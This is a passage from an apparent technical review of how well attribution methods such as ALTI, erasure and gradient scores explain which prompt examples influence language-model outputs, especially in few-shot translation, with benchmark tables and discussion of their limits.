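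Among the other methods, the simple gradient norm tended to do best, and Integrated Gradients, which is meant to improve on it, did worst of the gradient methods. Attention weights mostly failed. No method worked reliably across all tasks and models. Adding up token scores within an example gave much the same results as taking the highest score, so how the scores were combined was not the main problem. Accuracy also depended on the position of the decisive example, but the pattern varied by task and method.

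Gradient methods tended to be less accurate for larger models, so a method that works on a 7-billion-parameter model may fail on a much larger one. Asking the model to name the most helpful example worked better in larger models, especially on the recall task. But as the prompt grew from 10 to 100 examples in Gemma-2-2B, the model's answers about which example helped most got worse, while the gradient methods stayed about as accurate or improved.

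### When the model reasons first

Ye and colleagues also let the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-27B write out its reasoning on the add-or-multiply task before it answered. They then scored how much the examples contributed to the final answer.

| Method | Decisive example ranked first | In the top two | Share of the score on the written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | 11.3% | 17.4% | 82.1% |
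| Gradient norm | 12.4% | 37.6% | 35.4% |
| Gradient times input | 14.9% | 29.8% | 23.0% |
| Integrated Gradients | 8.9% | 22.7% | 42.9% |

Erasure did no better than chance, since guessing would again give 10% and 20%. This is probably because the reasoning already contains the rule or an intermediate result by the time the model answers. Removing the example at that point changes little, even if the model needed it to write the reasoning. The share attributed to the reasoning also varied by method, from 23% to 82%. For a model that analyses a sentence before translating it, scores for the final translation alone could therefore miss most of an example's influence.

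### How far this carries over to translation

The benchmark is most relevant to single choices between words, such as "lift" and "elevator", where one example can change which word the model picks. It also measured how much each example favoured the right answer over the answer from the other rule, a contrast that plain ALTI cannot make.

The benchmark is less relevant to whole translations. All the examples in a translation prompt show the same task, and the model has already learned much of what the task requires, so usually no single example is decisive. The benchmark also compares examples only with one another, so it does not test whether a method correctly divides contributions between the examples and the source sentence, which a source-to-example ratio depends on.

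In one condition of the 2024 translation study, the last example in the prompt was a copy of the test sentence and its translation, so it was almost certain which example should contribute most. In LLAMA-2, ALTI still ranked the first example highest, above the copy, far more often than expected by chance. This counts against ALTI as an explanation, unless LLAMA-2 was translating without using the copy. Erasing the copy would have shown whether it was.

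### Agreement with grammar

Arras and colleagues compared methods on about 29,000 sentences in which a verb has to agree with its subject. Each method scored how much each token contributed to the model's preference for, for example, "has" over "have". The table shows how often the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens. AttnLRP is a version of relevance propagation that also traces how the model computed its attention weights, instead of treating them as fixed.

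| Method | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama-3.2 1B | Llama-3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | 87% | 89% | 69% | 61% |
| AttnLRP | 71% | 78% | 88% | 89% |
| Gradient norm | 59% | 58% | 28% | 28% |
| Random scores | 28% | 28% | 24% | 24% |

ALTI-Logit, the extension of ALTI that scores contributions to a particular word, did best on GPT-2, but AttnLRP was clearly better on Llama. Arras and colleagues could not explain the reversal. Gradient norm, often second only to erasure in the in-context benchmark, was barely better than random on Llama. A method's good results on one task or model family are therefore weak evidence that it will work on another.

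This test measures whether the scores agree with grammar. It indicates faithfulness only if the model chose the verb form because of the subject, which is likely but not certain when the form is correct. The answer key can also be wrong. An earlier benchmark by the developers of ALTI-Logit counted the first subject in the sentence as correct, even when the verb belonged to another subject. On a measure of how highly the right word ranks, ALTI-Logit scored about 0.60 for GPT-2 small with the original answers and 0.81 with corrected ones.

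Arras and colleagues left out plain ALTI because earlier studies had found it inferior to methods of this kind, and because it does not explain a specific word.

### Two methods on the same translations

Mohammed and Niculae (2024), in *Context-Aware or Context-Insensitive?*, applied both ALTI-Logit and erasure to language models that translate a sentence using the preceding sentences and their translations. They used both methods because explanation methods often disagree. For 2,000 sentences with an ambiguous pronoun, they measured the percentage of the total score that went to the antecedent, the earlier noun that determines the pronoun's gender.

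By both methods, the antecedent received its lowest percentages in EuroLLM-9B and TowerInstruct 7B, the two best translators of the five models. The methods work very differently, so their agreement makes it less likely that the finding is an artefact of one of them. But the study applied the methods to measure how models use context and did not test whether either method is faithful.

Mohammed and Niculae supplied the correct translation up to the pronoun and scored the contributions to the correct pronoun. When TowerInstruct 7B wrote its own English-to-German translations, with five context sentences instead of two, it produced the correct pronoun only 30.7% of the time. So the scores may often explain a word that the model would not have written.

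### Feeding the scores to another model

Nourbakhsh and colleagues judged attribution methods by how much their scores helped a second model. They inserted scores from a trained encoder-decoder translation system, the teacher, into the attention of an untrained student. They reasoned that scores that capture how the teacher translates should help the student produce the same translation. They tested eight methods, not including ALTI, on translation into English from German, French and Arabic.

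From German to English, a student without any scores reached 25.8 BLEU. With scores from a Marian-MT teacher, combined with the student's own attention by multiplication, the results were:

| Scores given to the student | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None | 25.8 |
| GradientSHAP | 29.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 35.4 |
| Value Zeroing | 45.8 |
| Attention weights | 45.8 |

The contribution scores probably also give the student information about the answer, since it is unlikely to gain 20 BLEU just from learning how its teacher processes German. Nourbakhsh and colleagues calculated the scores for a finished translation and gave them to the student during testing as well as training. The table of scores has one column for each word of that translation, so it reveals the translation's length and something about which source word corresponds to each position. The researchers call this an oracle setting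 and treat the BLEU scores as a way to rank the methods, not as normal translation results.

The places where the scores helped also fit this explanation. Inserting them into the encoder greatly improved translation, but inserting them into cross-attention, the part that links the translation to the source, rarely helped and often did harm. If the student were only imitating how the teacher connects source and target words, we would expect the scores to help in cross-attention. Nourbakhsh and colleagues suggest the scores may also fail there because the student's translation can diverge from the one they were made for.

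In a separate experiment, they trained a network to reproduce the scores from the source and the translation. The more accurately it could reproduce a method's highest scores, the more that method had helped the student. Scores therefore seem to do well on the test if they are informative and easy for a transformer to learn, which could be true of both faithful and unfaithful scores.

### Checking scores against interventions

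The most direct test of faithfulness among the recent studies was of attention heads rather than parts of the input. Maka and colleagues used gradients to predict which heads would improve pronoun choice and similar decisions if they attended more to the helpful word. They then forced the heads to do so and measured the change in accuracy.

The result depended on what the gradients were computed for. Maka and colleagues scored how well the ranking put the useful attention heads at the top, with 1 being perfect. Gradients computed only for the probability of the correct word scored below 0.04 in six of seven tests. Gradients computed for the contrast between the correct word and the wrong alternatives scored between 0.45 and 0.68. For choices like these, a method that cannot compare alternatives may not explain why the model prefers one word to another.

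They also found that averages were more reliable than single cases. As they raised a head's attention step by step, the average gradient over many sentences changed steadily, while the gradients for individual sentences went up and down and even changed sign. This finding is about gradients in attention heads, so it might not apply to ALTI. But it is a reason to be careful with a ratio from one translation, even if the same method gives sensible averages.

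### From a higher score to a better explanation

It is tempting to reason that if part A has a higher contribution than part B, A explains the output better. With ALTI, this conclusion needs four premises:

1. ALTI correctly measures how much of the information in the final vector came from each part.
2. The output depends more on parts that supplied more of this information.
3. Each part has an influence of its own, regardless of what else is in the prompt.
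4. The parts of the input together account for the output.

The premise that ALTI measures information correctly is only approximately true, because the method assumes uniform blending and leaves out the feed-forward networks. The other premises can be false even if ALTI's measurements are perfect.

The output can depend heavily on format cues that carry very little information. Mohammed and Niculae replaced the context sentences and their translations with random tokens but kept the language labels. Llama-2 7B's COMET score for English to German fell from 81.2 with the real context to 42.6. Adding a short sentence that told the model to translate raised the score to 77.9, almost as high as the 79.0 it reached without any context, even though the instruction provides no vocabulary.

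In the 2024 study, a task description contributed less than any other part. It may really have mattered little, because the examples were intact and already showed the task. But ALTI's calculation would not raise the description's share just because the translation required it.

The premise that each part has its own influence does not hold when examples are redundant. An example can have a larger share than the source sentence even though the model needs only the source, as in the invented prompt about the train and the lift. Several redundant examples might still explain the output together, even if none does alone. Redundancy may partly account for the conflict over example sources and example targets, since several examples can supply the same information about the task.

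The scores leave out what the model learned in training. ALTI's contributions add up to 1 over the input tokens, so no share is left for knowledge stored in the weights. A better calculation could not correct this, because the translation needs both the input and the weights. The source word "Fahrstuhl" leads to "lift" only because the weights connect the two. A prompt's shares can indicate which parts of the input the model drew on, but not how much of the translation it could have produced from its own knowledge.

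In three tasks of the in-context benchmark, Gemma-2-2B followed its default rule almost every time when the examples fit two rules equally well. The examples cannot explain why it followed that rule rather than the other, but ALTI would still have divided 100% of the contribution among them and the other input tokens.

Something similar may happen in translation. Of the five models that Mohammed and Niculae analysed, TowerInstruct 7B had the highest percentage contribution from the context as a whole. But the real context raised its English-to-German COMET score by only 0.4 points, from 84.8 to 85.2, the smallest gain of the five. Llama-2 7B gained 2.2 points. The percentages and COMET scores come from different texts and context lengths, so the comparison is only suggestive. The results are consistent with a model that uses the context but could translate almost as well without it.

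### What a limited summary is good for

Contribution scores can be useful even though they leave out most of the process that produced the output. No explanation of a model with 7 billion parameters could include everything that affected the output, and a user may only want to know which part of a long prompt to look at. Training also matters less when comparing translations by the same model. The weights are the same, so if an example has a much larger share in one translation than in another, the difference comes from the text.

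Contribution scores don't have to be faithful for some uses, such as detecting hallucinations. A warning sign only has to correlate with the problem, and low source contribution identified TOWER's hallucinations well. But faithfulness is necessary for uses such as telling a user that the model chose a word because of a particular example.

Scores can also narrow down what to test. Maka and colleagues used gradients to select the most promising 3% of combinations of heads and words, then ran the computationally heavy intervention mainly on those. This reduced the computation by more than 96%, while the evidence still came from the interventions. The same approach would suit few-shot translation, with ALTI selecting which examples to remove. It would save little computation with five examples, because an experiment can test all 32 combinations, but it could help with hundreds if the scores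 were available.

### Prompts with a thousand examples

Newer experiments use prompts with far more examples than the 2024 study. *An Empirical Study of Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Machine Translation* tested up to 1,000 examples on two closed and two open models, translating between English and ten languages with little training data. Going from no examples to 1,000 raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's chrF++ scores for translation out of English by 3.7 to 35.6 points. The open models sometimes failed with 500 or 1,000 examples.

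At 33 tokens per sentence, 1,000 examples of two sentences each come to 66,000 tokens, 165 times the 400-token limit of the 2024 study. ALTI's memory use grows with the square of the length, so it would need about 27,000 times as much memory. It also needs access to the model's internals, which is not available for Gemini.

Individual shares would mean little at that scale anyway, since the average example could contribute at most 0.1%. A more useful question is which set of examples works better, and an experiment can answer that directly. The study compared random examples with ones selected by BM25, a search formula that favours texts with the same rare words. These are Gemini's average chrF++ scores for translation from English:

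| Examples | Random | Selected by BM25 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 34.4 | 36.7 |
| 50 | 37.5 | 40.3 |
| 250 | 40.2 | 41.2 |
| 1,000 | 41.7 | 41.8 |

Fifty selected examples were about as good as 250 random ones. This comparison shows how much the choice of examples affects quality without scoring any of them individually. But it applies only to averages, so it cannot explain a particular translation.

### Models that name the fragments they use

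Researchers can train a model to write down which examples it used, so they don't have to infer it. Bouthors and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to divide the source sentence into short units, list a translation for each, and then translate the whole sentence. Each listed translation may be taken directly from an example, adapted from one, or new. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, produced the lists used for training.

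With these lists, the model on average translated better than a version trained without them in 14 of 16 combinations of language and subject area. Adding a draft translation after the list tended to worsen the results, although the draft was usually a combination of the listed fragments.

The lists are easier to check than contribution scores. Bouthors and colleagues show a case where only some of the French fragments appear in the example, and a program could find the matches by searching the prompt. For the prompt about the lift, a line linking "Fahrstuhl" to "lift" would match the second example, and a user could see this without knowing anything about attribution.

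A match proves only that the fragment was available. The model might have produced the word without the example, or the list might not affect the translation. To test the list's effect, one can change "lift" to "elevator" in it, leave the examples as they are, and let the model continue. If the translation changes to "elevator", it depends on the list. Removing the second example before the model writes the list would show whether the list depends on that example.
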